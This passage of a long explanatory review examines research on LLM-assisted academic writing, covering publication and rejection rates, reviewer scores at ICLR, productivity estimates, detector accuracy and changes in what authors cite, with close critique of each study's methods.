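| 0 (dense) | 21% lower | 8% lower | 18% lower |
| 25 (very dense) | 28% lower | 17% lower | 34% lower |

On arXiv, LLM-assisted papers do worse at all four levels, though the gap almost closes for plain abstracts. Because of rounding, the 3 percent could be anything from 1 to 6. On bioRxiv and SSRN, the gap closes at a complexity slightly below −20, and below that LLM-assisted papers do better than ordinary ones. The top and bottom rows are the least reliable, because the model assumes a straight line and fewer abstracts have such extreme scores.

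So "lower acceptance rates" is a fair description of arXiv, at least for papers published by mid-2024. For the other two servers, it holds only for papers with denser abstracts. The gap is also smaller than the percentages may suggest, because they compare odds rather than chances of publication. If an ordinary arXiv paper with a dense abstract had a 45 percent chance of publication, 21 percent lower odds would mean a 39 percent chance.

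### Reviewers' scores at a conference

Because some authors never submit their preprints to a journal, the researchers repeated the analysis with 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference, all of which went to reviewers. The deadline, in September 2023, was the first for ICLR since the release of ChatGPT. Reviewers could give a rating of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. A 5 means marginally below the threshold for acceptance, and a 6 marginally above it.

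The pattern was the same. For each 50-point rise in complexity, the average rating rose by about 0.25 points for ordinary papers and fell by about 0.15 for LLM-assisted ones. At a complexity of 0, LLM-assisted papers scored 0.24 points lower than ordinary ones. At −50, they scored 0.16 points higher. These differences are small on a scale where the smallest step is a full point, and the model behind them has no controls. Their precision is also unclear, because the supplement reports a standard error of 0.003 for the 0.24-point difference, which seems far too small for 28,000 ratings that vary by nearly two points.

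Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found a much larger gap at the same conference. They used the same kind of detector, with the same cut-off of 0.15, on papers and reviews from 2024 and 2025. In reviews that showed no sign of LLM use, LLM-assisted papers averaged a rating of 4.15 and other papers 5.12. The most common rating was 3 for LLM-assisted papers and 6 for the rest. The gap may be larger partly because the detector flagged few papers, only 3.3 percent at the 2025 conference, and these may be the most heavily AI-written ones.

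ICLR reviewers also give separate marks, on four-point scales, for several aspects of a paper. LLM-assisted papers got lower marks for both soundness (2.23 against 2.59) and presentation (2.30 against 2.61). The lower presentation marks suggest that AI didn't make weak papers look good to reviewers, at least on average, because that effect should have been strongest in presentation.

Among accepted papers, the two groups had nearly identical ratings, 6.48 and 6.47. A conference accepts papers largely because of their ratings, so accepted papers will have similar ratings whatever the rejected ones were like. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the best AI-assisted work is as good as any other. The shares at each end of the scale are more informative. Sharma and colleagues sorted papers by the rating of one randomly chosen human reviewer. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2 percent of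 those rated 3 or lower and 2.2 percent of those rated 8 or higher.

The ratings have become harder to interpret because reviewers use LLMs too. At the 2025 conference, 27 percent of reviews showed substantial LLM text, almost double the previous year's share. These reviews were more lenient towards weak papers, whether or not LLMs had helped write them. In these reviews, LLM-assisted papers averaged 4.78 and others 5.37, which narrows the gap from 0.97 points to 0.59. The Science study pooled all reviews, so it may somewhat understate the gap at ICLR.

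### Other signs of polished prose

The Flesch score is only one way to measure style, so Kusumegi and colleagues tried four others. They split the score into its two parts, word length and sentence length. They also counted promotional words from a standard list and present participial clauses, such as "suggesting therapeutic potential" in the dense sentence about mice.

Word length, participial clauses and promotional words all showed the reversal. The groups diverged much less in sentence length, so the researchers concluded that vocabulary mainly drives the result. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that abstracts in 2024 had more complex words but simpler sentences.

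The table gives the percentages for the two features that aren't part of the Flesch score, with LLM-assisted abstracts first.

| Source | Participial clauses | Promotional words |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1.08% and 0.48% | 1.64% and 0.97% |
| bioRxiv | 0.81% and 0.37% | 1.52% and 1.03% |
| SSRN | 0.74% and 0.25% | 2.05% and 1.32% |
| ICLR | 1.19% and 0.69% | 2.11% and 1.55% |

Peng and colleagues had already shown that promotional language goes with success in science. The Science study found the same for ordinary papers but the opposite for LLM-assisted ones. The main reversal also reappeared when the researchers rebuilt their detector with an older GPT-3.5 model and with Llama 2.

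These repeats are weaker evidence than they seem, because they may all measure the same thing. Long words, participial clauses and promotional language are typical of LLM prose, and an abstract written entirely by an LLM will usually contain more of them than one in which it rewrote a single sentence. Among papers that the detector flags, an abstract's score on these measures may therefore mostly reflect how much of it the LLM wrote. The plainest of these abstracts would include some that an LLM barely touched and some that the detector flagged by mistake.

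If so, the reversal means that journals were less likely to publish papers that relied more heavily on AI, and the density of the prose may not have mattered. The models can't separate the two explanations because they include LLM use only as a yes-or-no variable. Adding the alpha score to them would be a simple test.

### What publication leaves out

A preprint from January 2023 had almost 18 months to reach a journal before the data end, while one from May 2024 had only a few weeks. LLM use grew over this period, so LLM-assisted papers are newer on average and would have a lower publication rate even if they were as good. The controls for month account for this by comparing papers of the same age.

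The publication measure doesn't separate success from speed, though. Some authors post a preprint on the day they submit it, and others wait until a journal has accepted it. If people who write with AI tend to post earlier, fewer of their papers will have a published version after six months, even if the same number do in the end. A biologist who tries Nature before a specialist journal will also wait longer to publish than a colleague who goes straight to the specialist journal. The measure counts a paper in Nature the same as one in a journal that accepts almost anything.

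A better test is now possible because even the newest preprints in the study are well over two years old. Anyone with the list could look up their outcomes again and see whether the gap on arXiv has closed.

The controls for field also help account for differences in review time, since economists often wait years for a decision that biologists get in months. Without these controls, the detector's errors could also create a false gap. Wu and Yao found that the detector gives much higher scores to human-written abstracts in economics and management than in mathematics. If it wrongly flags many papers in a slow field, LLM-assisted papers as a group will seem to do badly.

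The SSRN figures also undercount published papers, because Kusumegi and colleagues looked for published versions by searching OpenAlex for the preprint's exact title. That search misses papers whose titles changed or that appeared in venues OpenAlex doesn't cover. The researchers checked 50 unmatched SSRN preprints by hand and found that 5 had been published, 3 under a slightly different title and 2 in venues outside OpenAlex. They call the error from title changes modest.

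It looks larger next to the number of publications they did find. In their SSRN chart, the chance of publication is below 20 percent. If 10 of every 100 preprints had a match, and a tenth of the other 90 had also been published, the search would miss almost half of the published papers. Fifty preprints are too few for a precise estimate, but the SSRN results clearly deserve less weight than the others. The researchers repeated the analysis with a looser title search, which found more publications and still showed the reversal. But a looser search can't find papers in journals missing from OpenAlex, which would matter if authors who use LLMs publish in those journals more often.

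ICLR avoids most of these problems, but it is a single conference in a field that the main arXiv analysis excludes. Journal records would be better evidence for other fields because they include rejected submissions. The next section covers acceptance rates at one journal, Organization Science.

### Do reviewers mark papers down for sounding like AI?

Perhaps the research was just as good and reviewers disliked the prose. By late 2023, many scientists had learned to recognise ChatGPT's style, and a reviewer who spots it may trust the rest of the paper less. Both publication and ICLR ratings would then make LLM-assisted papers look worse than they are. The Science study does not control for this.

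The experiment by Hazra and colleagues comes closer to an answer because it kept the research the same. They had GPT-4o write a new abstract for each of 45 published computer science papers, using extracts of the text. They then randomly assigned the 297 editors either original or AI abstracts to revise, and offered a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted the result. Three reviewers, who didn't know where an abstract came from, compared each revised version with the published original and voted on whether it represented the research well.

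When neither the reviewers nor the editors knew the source, reviewers accepted 70.6 percent of the abstracts that had started as AI text and 73.0 percent of those that had started as human text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the editors did know, reviewers accepted 77.3 percent of the AI versions and 73.6 percent of the human ones, which could also be due to chance.

This makes a large penalty for AI-sounding prose unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. With 225 abstracts in each group, the margin of error is about plus or minus 8 percentage points. The arXiv gap for dense abstracts, 6 points in the example above, is smaller than that. The task was also more lenient toward AI text than real peer review is. Reviewers saw only abstracts, they knew the underlying research was the same as in the original, and people had already edited the text.

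In Sharma and colleagues' data, when one human reviewer had rated a paper 3 or lower, the other human reviewers gave LLM-assisted papers about one point less than ordinary ones. When that first rating was 8 or higher, the other reviewers scored both groups about the same. If reviewers simply deducted points for AI prose, the highly rated papers should have lost points too. But the top group contains only 29 LLM-assisted papers, and their authors may have edited the AI text more carefully.

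### Weak papers or weaker papers?

Even if LLM-assisted papers are worse on average, AI may not have made them worse. Sharma and colleagues note that less experienced authors may be more likely to use LLMs and may also write weaker papers for unrelated reasons. A doctoral student without a senior co-author might use ChatGPT for the writing and submit a less substantial study than an established group would. The student's paper would have had a lower chance of publication even without ChatGPT.

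The controls for month and field don't address this, and the publication models include no information about authors, such as their experience, institution, country or team size. Kusumegi and colleagues could have added such controls, as they did for reference lists elsewhere in the supplement. There they controlled for team size and first author, so that the model compares papers by the same person. The difference in the age of cited work between LLM-assisted and other papers then shrank by more than half on every server. Nobody knows how much of the publication gap would remain with the same controls.

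The same author may also use AI more for some papers than for others. A physicist may spend weeks writing up a strong result and leave the write-up of a minor one to ChatGPT. Controlling for the author wouldn't remove this difference.

Average quality can fall even when AI makes no paper worse. Suppose a chemist writes four papers a year, each with a 50 percent chance of publication. With an LLM, she also writes up a small result that she would otherwise have left unwritten, and this fifth paper has a 20 percent chance. Her average chance falls to 44 percent, but the first four papers are as good as before, and she can expect slightly more publications in total. Journals have one more weak manuscript to review. That would be a burden, and it is close to what editors complain about, but it is different from AI damaging research that scientists would have done anyway.

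In these studies, "lower quality" means only that a paper was less likely to have been published in a journal by mid-2024, or that conference reviewers gave it lower ratings. Both measures depend partly on quality, but also on the paper's novelty, its fit with the venue and luck in who reviews it. Finding out whether the science itself was worse would require rerunning analyses, checking proofs or repeating experiments for a sample of LLM-assisted papers and a matched sample of others. The Science study did none of this, so its measure would rank a published paper full of errors above a correct one that was never submitted to a journal.

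## What do other studies find about AI, output and quality?

Other researchers also find that scientists who write with AI produce more papers, but their estimates of the increase range from about 5 to 72 percent, and they disagree about quality. Editors at one management journal rejected submissions with heavy AI writing far more often than the rest. But social scientists who seem to write with AI publish in journals about as prestigious as before. Both results can be true, because the first covers all submissions and the second covers only published papers.

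Most of the evidence comes from four studies. *More Versus Better*, by the AI task force of the journal Organization Science (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), examines submissions to the journal. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025) tracks social and behavioural scientists through their published articles. Two of the three researchers also worked on the study of American English described earlier. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines grants from two large US funders, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Bekkerman and colleagues, whose word counts are described earlier, also looked for changes in the number and content of papers.

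| Study | Material | Period | Sign of AI use | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartenberg and colleagues | 6,957 submissions to one journal | January 2021 to February 2026 | Score from Pangram, a commercial detector | Editors' decisions, readability |
| Filimonovic and colleagues | Articles by 107,418 researchers | 2019 to 2025 | Rise in an author's use of 12 words | Prestige of the journal |
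| Qian and colleagues | 5,700 applications and 131,000 awards | 2021 to 2025 | Alpha score, as in the Science study | Funding, citations, distance from earlier grants |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | 2.5 million full papers | 2015 to 2025 | None, only trends before and after 2022 | Vocabulary, structure, variety of topics |

### How many more papers?

Organization Science received 42 percent more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. Gartenberg and colleagues present this as the rise since the release of ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was available for about half of the earlier period, so this isn't a clean comparison of before and after.

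They attribute nearly all of the increase to AI because submissions with little or no AI writing declined, while those with more AI writing grew by enough to account for the overall increase. But this doesn't show why people submitted more papers. Suppose the number of management researchers grew by 42 percent and half of all authors began drafting with ChatGPT. Human-written papers would decline and AI-written ones would account for the entire rise, even if AI hadn't led to any extra papers. Submissions to one journal can also rise because authors send it papers they would previously have sent elsewhere.

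There is better evidence that incentives play a part. Many business schools reward publication in the University of Texas at Dallas's list of 24 journals, which includes Organization Science. Gartenberg and colleagues identified 48 schools that had responded strongly to the list after it appeared in 2005, and matched them with 48 that hadn't. After ChatGPT came out, the responsive schools each sent Organization Science about 0.1 more papers a month than their counterparts, or a little over one a year. All the difference was in papers with signs of AI writing. The difference shrank to 0.07 papers a month when the researchers left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong.

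Filimonovic and colleagues counted articles across all the journals in Scopus, a large database of publications, so switching between those journals doesn't change an author's count. They started with 65 words that earlier studies had linked to LLMs and kept the 12 whose frequency had at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. They classed an author as an AI-assisted writer if these words made up a larger share of the author's titles and abstracts in 2023 to 2025 than in 2019 to 2022. They then paired each of these authors with a similar one whose share hadn't risen, matching them on yearly output, field, career length and several other characteristics.

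The two groups published the same number of articles before ChatGPT. The AI-assisted writers then published 19 percent more than their counterparts in 2023, 42 percent more in 2024 and 72 percent more in 2025. The average author in the sample published 0.64 articles in 2022, so a 72 percent increase is less than half an article a year. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch summarised an earlier version of the study in the online publication ProMarket in January 2026. That version, with data through 2024, reported increases of 15 percent for 2023 and 36 percent for 2024.

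### More papers, more chances to use a marker word

Filimonovic and colleagues in Basel start everyone's "after" period in January 2023 rather than at an author's first flagged paper, so their study avoids the bias that Renault and colleagues found in the Science study. But they acknowledge a related problem, which is that people who publish more provide more text to classify. A sociologist with five abstracts since 2022 is more likely to have used at least one of the 12 words, and so to count as an AI-assisted writer, than a colleague with one short abstract.

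A toy calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that LLMs have no effect on output and that every author averages two papers over the three years, following a Poisson distribution. Nobody used a marker word before 2023. The share of papers that contain one, p, is then 10 percent in 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 30 percent in 2025. On average, each author writes 0.4 papers with a marker word and 1.6 without. The sample includes only people who published at least once after 2022. In any one year, the output of authors with a marker word, divided by the output of those without, is:

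[(1 − p) + p ÷ (1 − e^−0.4)] ÷ [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − e^−1.6)]

The result is a false increase of 7 percent in 2023, 40 percent in 2024 and 84 percent in 2025. It grows because later papers are more likely to contain a marker word, so an author who publishes many papers in 2025 is especially likely to be placed in the AI group.

The similarity to the published 19, 42 and 72 percent may be a coincidence, because I made up the share of papers with marker words and the real analysis also controls for the number of co-authors, which rises with output. But this kind of classification can by itself produce equal output before 2023 followed by steady growth, so that pattern is weak evidence of a real effect.

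Filimonovic and colleagues tried many other definitions of AI users, and their estimates for 2025 ranged from 52 to 88 percent. The lowest came from classifying authors only by their single-author papers. All these definitions use papers from the same years to identify AI users and to measure their output. A better test would classify authors by their papers from 2023 and count what they published in 2024 and 2025. Kusumegi and colleagues separated the years this way in their reply to the timing critique and still found an increase.

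The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Filimonovic and colleagues estimate a 2025 increase of 97 percent in countries whose languages are distant from English, compared with 57 percent in native English-speaking countries. If marker words spread faster in the first group, the false part of the increase could be larger there.

### A smaller increase from grants

Qian and colleagues avoid this link between detection and output by scoring the abstracts of NSF and NIH grants for AI use, then counting the publications that acknowledged each grant. Publishing more papers from a grant doesn't change the AI score of its abstract. They also compared each investigator's grants with one another, which removes the effect of lasting differences between investigators.

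Among NIH grants that started in 2023 or 2024, those with high AI scores (the 75th percentile) led to about 5 percent more publications than those with low scores (the 25th percentile). For NSF grants, the researchers found no significant relationship.

The 5 percent increase isn't directly comparable with the larger estimates. It reflects a moderate difference in AI use between two grant abstracts, not the difference between scientists who use LLMs and scientists who don't. An investigator might also write a grant application without AI, then use AI for every paper that follows. Still, Qian and colleagues give a sensible reason why the increase might be small: an LLM speeds up writing, but researchers on a funded project also have to recruit people, collect data and run experiments.

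### Did whole fields speed up?

If AI greatly increased the output of many scientists, the total number of papers should have started to grow faster. Bekkerman and colleagues tested this by fitting a line to the yearly number of papers in each discipline and region, and allowing its slope to change in 2022. The table gives the yearly growth in papers before and after that point. Asterisks mark changes that are statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

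| Discipline | North America | Europe | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1,202 → 3,501* | 975 → 2,099* | 1,030 → 4,536* |
| Physics | −1 → 445* | 35 → 624 | 359 → 1,182* |
| Mathematics | −52 → 147 | −64 → 216 | 252 → 555* |
| Health sciences | 1,937 → 263 | 1,670 → −436* | 2,858 → 6,365 |
| Life sciences | 599 → 1,133 | 412 → −26 | 1,049 → 3,182 |

Growth clearly sped up in computer science and in parts of physics. Bekkerman and colleagues associate this with LLMs, but they have no comparison group, and computer science was already expanding because of interest in AI. They think the apparent jump in the health and life sciences in Asia mostly reflects a slowdown in 2022 caused by Covid.

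They conclude that most trends from before 2023 continued. But with only 11 yearly observations, their test can miss large changes. In the Asian health sciences, for example, yearly growth more than doubled without reaching the 1 percent threshold. The table also counts total papers rather than papers per scientist, so it can't show whether individuals became more productive.

The researchers checked the size of author teams, which had been growing for years. After 2022, growth sped up significantly in Asian computer science, from 0.22 to 0.31 extra authors per paper each year, but hardly anywhere else. Filimonovic and colleagues found that AI-assisted writers had 17 percent more co-authors in 2025 than their counterparts. These writers also had 36 percent more single-authored papers, so Filimonovic and colleagues don't think larger teams alone explain the growth in output.

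### Rejections at Organization Science

Unlike preprint data, a journal's records show which papers it rejected. Gartenberg and colleagues could follow each submission from the editor's first look to the decision after review. Many papers receive a "desk rejection" at that first look, without going to reviewers. They grouped the papers submitted since ChatGPT's release by the AI score of their abstracts.

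| | 0–15% AI | 15–30% AI | 30–70% AI | Above 70% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 2,754 | 771 | 717 | 473 |
| Desk rejections | 43.7% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 69.6% |
| Invitations to revise and resubmit | 11.9% | 13.1% | 5.6% | 3.2% |

The last row shows invitations to revise, not acceptances. An invitation usually comes before acceptance, but a paper can still be rejected after one. Some other papers had no decision yet. Of the 144 heavily AI-written papers that went to reviewers, 83 were rejected and 15 received an invitation, so the other 46 were presumably still under review.

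Most of the gap appears at the first screening. Among papers with a decision after review, 15 percent of the heavily AI-written ones and 23 percent of the most human-looking ones received an invitation. The counts in the editorial's table give desk rejection rates of 62 percent for papers above 30 percent AI and 43 percent for those below, a gap of 19 percentage points, although the text puts the gap at nearly 30 points.

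Light use of AI seems to have done no harm. Papers with scores between 15 and 30 percent did at least as well as those with lower scores.

Heavier users of AI differ from other authors in ways that matter to editors. Teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries had a desk rejection rate about 32 points higher than other teams with the same AI score. When Gartenberg and colleagues accounted for where teams were based, the estimated difference in desk rejection rate between fully human and fully AI-written abstracts fell from 27 to 19 points. AI writing didn't reduce these teams' disadvantage at the first screening.

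When the researchers compared papers by the same author, AI writing no longer had a statistically significant association with the journal's decision. The editorial mentions this result only briefly, but it is important for interpreting the table, because many authors who rely heavily on AI may be people whose papers the journal would have rejected anyway. This comparison uses less of the data, though, so it could miss a modest penalty.

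AI-written reviews don't seem to explain the rejections either. More than 30 percent of the journal's recent reviews show signs of AI writing, and those reviews discuss theory more and data less. But Gartenberg and colleagues found no significant relationship between the AI scores of a paper's reviews and its chance of rejection.

### How well Pangram finds AI writing

These comparisons depend on Pangram, which rarely mistakes human writing for AI but misses a lot of AI writing. According to *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram labelled only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts as AI-generated. But it labelled 26.5 percent of AI-rewritten social science abstracts and 45.2 percent of AI-rewritten health science abstracts as fully human. The share it missed varied greatly with the LLM version.

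So the papers in Organization Science's highest group almost certainly contain AI writing, while the lowest group probably includes many whose AI writing went undetected. A change of model could also move papers between groups from one year to the next. The table therefore compares papers that Pangram flags as AI-written with papers it doesn't, which isn't quite the same as comparing papers written with and without AI.

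### Prestige, citations and readable prose

Filimonovic and colleagues measured quality by a journal's citation-based prestige, fixed at its 2019 level. For AI-assisted writers, average journal prestige rose by about 1 percent relative to their counterparts in both 2024 and 2025. The increase disappeared when the researchers classified authors only by their single-authored papers, and they call it the least robust of their findings.

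The average doesn't show that the range of journals widened in both directions. In 2025, an AI-assisted writer's most prestigious journal was about 5 percent higher on the scale, and their least prestigious was 3 percent lower. Publishing more papers widens this range even if nothing else changes, just as rolling more dice makes both a one and a six more likely. With the number of papers held constant, the most prestigious journal was still 2.8 percent higher, but the decline at the bottom was no longer significant.

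In ProMarket, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch described the earlier results as an increase in papers "without any decline in quality". This is reassuring only to the extent that the increase is real. If some of it comes from how the researchers identified AI users, fewer extra papers could have lowered the average quality.

Scientists could also be publishing equally good work while sending journals much more weak work. If an economist uses ChatGPT to finish two extra papers, Organization Science might reject both, and a less selective journal might eventually accept one. Organization Science would then record two more rejections, while Scopus would list one more publication and omit the other paper. The two studies also define AI users differently. Filimonovic and colleagues count anyone whose use of 12 words increased slightly, so their group probably includes many light users, who did fine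 at Organization Science.

Gartenberg and colleagues checked whether rejected papers had been published in other journals. They found 1.9 percent of the heavily AI-written papers (about 8), none in selective journals, and 0.8 percent of those with the lowest AI scores (about 33), including some in top journals. Many of the low-scoring papers date from before ChatGPT, so there had been years to publish them, and the search must have missed most of those that were published. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often rejected AI-written papers are eventually published.

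Studies of citations have found little difference between AI-assisted work and the rest. At NIH, Qian and colleagues found that the total number of papers rose, but the number in the top 5 percent by citations did not increase significantly. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports similar visibility and impact for LLM-assisted and other papers in a set of 69,209 health informatics articles. All of those articles had been published, so the comparison leaves out weak drafts that journals rejected.

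The readability results are more negative, if being easier to read counts as better writing. At Organization Science, the average abstract in the highest AI group was about 1.3 standard deviations harder to read than the average in the lowest group, which Gartenberg and colleagues call lower writing quality. They used the same Flesch formula as Kusumegi and colleagues but found the opposite of the pattern among ordinary preprints. Even in the lowest AI group, the papers that survived screening were slightly easier to read than the average submission. This may be because one management journal's preferences differ from those of thousands of other journals.

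### Are the ideas becoming more alike?

Qian and colleagues measured a grant's originality by how much its abstract differed from those the same agency had funded the year before. They used a language model to calculate the average difference, then ranked each abstract against others from the same year. A high AI score, compared with a low one, was associated with an originality rank about 5 percentile points lower for NSF awards and 4 points lower for NIH awards. The same pattern appeared among applications, including unsuccessful ones, from two US universities.

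To test whether AI had only made the wording more alike, the researchers had an LLM rewrite abstracts from 2021 without changing the content. This hardly changed the abstracts' distance from earlier grants, which suggests that the projects themselves were closer to recent ones. But AI may not be the reason, since investigators might use it more for safe, routine projects than for unusual ones.

Applications with high AI scores had about a 4-point better chance of NIH funding, but no detectable advantage at NSF. NIH reviewers may favour projects that clearly build on earlier work, and LLMs may help investigators present their plans that way. Qian and colleagues stress that this is speculation. Their confidential data cover only 4,100 NIH and 1,600 NSF applications, all from those two universities.

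Bekkerman and colleagues compared the vocabulary of randomly chosen papers and found little sign that whole disciplines were converging. Computer science papers have become more alike since 2015, but the trend didn't speed up after 2022. In the health and life sciences, the decline in variety did speed up, but most of it disappeared once the researchers removed 105 standard phrases about licences, author roles and similar matters.

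This doesn't contradict the results for grants. If only some scientists rely heavily on AI, and their projects move a few percentile points closer to recent work, the average distance between two random papers in a large field will barely change. Bekkerman and colleagues would also miss a change within a narrow specialty, because two random papers rarely share a topic.

### What happens when people lose access?

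A sudden ban is closer to an experiment, because users don't choose when it starts. Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns and allowed it again on 28 April. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the regulator gave no warning and wasn't reacting to the technology's economic effects. Researchers can therefore compare Italians with people in countries where ChatGPT stayed available.

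The results for programmers are mixed. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 36,000 GitHub users in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). After Italy banned ChatGPT, less experienced programmers there briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports an immediate 8.7 percent drop in the productivity of Italian open-source developers, based on a short window around the ban. Some people probably used a VPN to get around the ban, which would make its effect look smaller.

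We can't learn much about scientific papers from any of this, because a paper takes months or years, while a programmer's output can change within days. A chemist who lost ChatGPT for four weeks could finish her manuscript in May instead of April.

Comparing countries with and without official access to ChatGPT would reveal little about its effect on output, even where restrictions are long-lasting, because researchers in restricted countries use it anyway. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, but *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) reports that its use in preprints was 7.7 percent higher in countries with restrictions than elsewhere. Use was also higher in restricted Asian countries than in unrestricted Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Overall, about 12.6 percent of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT by August 2023.

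*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with scientists. Its sample started with 34,340 preprints posted on arXiv between January and June 2024. Within each of 150 fields, the researchers randomly chose which papers would receive AI feedback, to study later revisions and the authors' adoption of new tools. This design is well suited to testing whether AI feedback changes a paper, but less suited to testing whether LLMs lead scientists to write more papers, because everyone in the sample had already finished one and could use an LLM regardless of the assignment.

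### Which models does this evidence cover?

Most of these studies cover the early use of LLMs, even when their data run to 2025. Filimonovic and colleagues note that authors may have written many of the articles published in 2023, and some from 2024, before ChatGPT was available. Qian and colleagues counted publications up to November 2025, but the grants that funded them started in 2023 or 2024, so some of the grant applications also predate ChatGPT. The Italian ban came only four months after ChatGPT's release.

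Organization Science has the most recent data, up to February 2026, when the journal's authors could use much stronger models than the scientists in the Science study had. But Pangram, like the other detectors, detects AI use only in writing, and AI can now also do much more of the literature searching and analysis.

The only hint about uses of AI beyond writing comes from a small comparison by Filimonovic and colleagues. In 2025, the estimated increase in output among AI users was 97 percent in subfields that involve a lot of coding and 62 percent in those that mainly involve writing. This could mean that AI was already saving researchers time on analysis as well as prose. But the coding group contains only 2,122 people, and Filimonovic and colleagues identified AI users in both groups by the same 12 words.

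## Did AI change what scientists read and cite?

Scientists who wrote with LLMs in 2023 and early 2024 probably cited slightly newer work. There is weaker evidence that they also cited more books and lesser-known papers. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that AI directs scholars to "a broader body of knowledge", but they measured the format, age and citation counts of the works, not how many different works people used.

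### Two predictions

LLMs learn from far more text than anyone can read, so an LLM could point a biologist to a useful paper in a journal she has never opened. But famous papers appear more often in that text, so an LLM might keep suggesting the same ones. That would strengthen what sociologists call the Matthew effect, in which well-known papers attract citations because they are already well known.

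Experiments on LLMs mostly support the second prediction. According to *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), LLMs asked for reference lists strongly favour highly cited papers, prestigious journals, short titles and recent work. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) describes a test in which LLMs chose references from randomly selected papers. Every model concentrated its citations on a few papers and consistently left out others, while human experts given the same papers showed no comparable effect.

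These experiments show what LLMs suggest, but a scientist can ignore the suggestions. The Science study looked at what people actually opened and cited.

### Readers who came from Bing

Microsoft released Bing Chat, which was based on GPT-4, on 7 February 2023. Kusumegi and colleagues compared what people who reached arXiv from Bing and from Google read each week, before and after that date. They kept only users who had opened papers both before and after the launch, and dropped anyone with more than 1,000 visits as a probable bot.

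After the launch, the rate at which Bing users opened books rose 26.3 percent relative to Google users. "Books" are arXiv documents that OpenAlex lists as books or book chapters. The works Bing users opened were also 0.18 years (about two months) newer and had fewer citations, relative to Google users.

This test has a big advantage over the rest of the study because it doesn't depend on detecting AI writing. Microsoft chose the date, and the logs record which search engine each reader used.

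The logs don't show whether a Bing user had used the chat tool or clicked on an ordinary search result, and many of these visits involved no AI. Kusumegi and colleagues say this makes their estimate conservative, since ordinary searches dilute any effect of the chat tool. That is right if the chat tool caused the change, but its effect would then have to be large. If one Bing visit in ten came through chat, chat users would have had to open books at 3.6 times the usual rate to produce a 26.3 percent rise overall.

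The data also cover only about five weeks before the launch, all in January and early February, which is a short time to check that reading trends were similar among Bing and Google users. If students were more likely to use one search engine than the other, the start of a new term could change the two groups' reading differently.

Even if the chat tool did change which arXiv papers Bing users opened, they might not have been reading more broadly. Suppose a physics student wants to know the main result of a famous paper. Before February she would have clicked through to arXiv, but now Bing's chat tool answers her question without her opening the paper. Less famous papers would then make up a larger share of the remaining visits from Bing, even though she hasn't discovered any new work. The logs also include anyone who opened an arXiv paper, whether or not they were a scientist or cited it.

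### What LLM users cite

Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether reference lists also changed by comparing LLM adopters with non-adopters, as they had for output. They used three-month periods instead of single months because many authors post nothing in a given month. On average, adopters cited 11.9 percent more books, their references were 0.379 years (four and a half months) newer, and the works they cited had 2.34 percent fewer citations.

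| Change after first LLM-assisted paper | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to books | +14.1% | +7.8% | +2.5% (n.s.) |
| Median age of references | −0.44 years | −0.22 years | −0.42 years |
| Citations of the works cited | −4.3% | −0.8% | −0.9% (n.s.) |

The results marked "n.s." are not statistically significant. Both are from SSRN, where the researchers had reference data for only 48 percent of papers, compared with 92 percent on arXiv and 98 percent on bioRxiv.

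The 2.34 percent drop in citation counts is tiny, equivalent to a paper having about 98 citations instead of 100. Some of the drop probably follows from the change in age, because the researchers counted citations as of July 2024, when a paper from 2023 had had little time to collect any. Their model doesn't adjust for this. The wording in the author version is more cautious than in the Science article: the cited works "show no evidence of being more impactful".

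The younger references don't help decide between the two predictions either, because LLMs favoured recent papers as well as famous ones in the experiments that support the Matthew effect.

### Does the timing objection apply here?

These estimates also use the date of an author's first flagged paper as the date the author adopted AI. Renault and colleagues tested only how that rule affects the number of papers, but their objection also applies to citations, though less strongly.

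The rule makes authors look less productive before adoption, but having fewer papers doesn't make their references older. If the detector flagged papers at random, the average age of an author's references should be the same before and after the first flag.

But the detector is more likely to flag some kinds of papers than others. An astronomer who never uses an LLM might write some papers on the history of star catalogues and others on new telescopes, which cite more recent work. If her telescope papers contain more of the words that LLMs use often, her first flagged paper will probably be one of those. Telescope papers would then be underrepresented before her "adoption" but not after it, so her references would seem to become more recent.

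The result for books is more sensitive to how many papers an author posts, because it is a count. An author who posts three papers in a quarter will usually cite more books than one who posts a single paper. The researchers adjusted for the number of other references, which should remove much of this effect, but perhaps not all. The estimate also depends heavily on how they group the data. When they grouped each author's papers into one period before adoption and one after, the estimated increase in books cited rose from 11.9 to 25.6 percent.

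The supplement has a better check that doesn't use adoption dates. Kusumegi and colleagues compared LLM-assisted papers with other papers posted since ChatGPT's release. They first compared papers from the same month and field, then also accounted for team size and who the first author was. The table shows their coefficients for books and citations, converted to percentages.

| LLM-assisted papers compared with others | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
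|---|---|---|---|
| Books, same month and field | +7.9% | +7.4% | +27.8% |
| Books, also same first author | +4.3% (n.s.) | +1.4% (n.s.) | +7.0% (n.s.) |
| Reference age, same month and field | −1.65 years | −0.55 years | −1.42 years |
| Reference age, also same first author | −0.50 years | −0.25 years | −0.32 years (n.s.) |
| Citations, same month and field | +2.2% | −0.4% (n.s.) | −5.3% |
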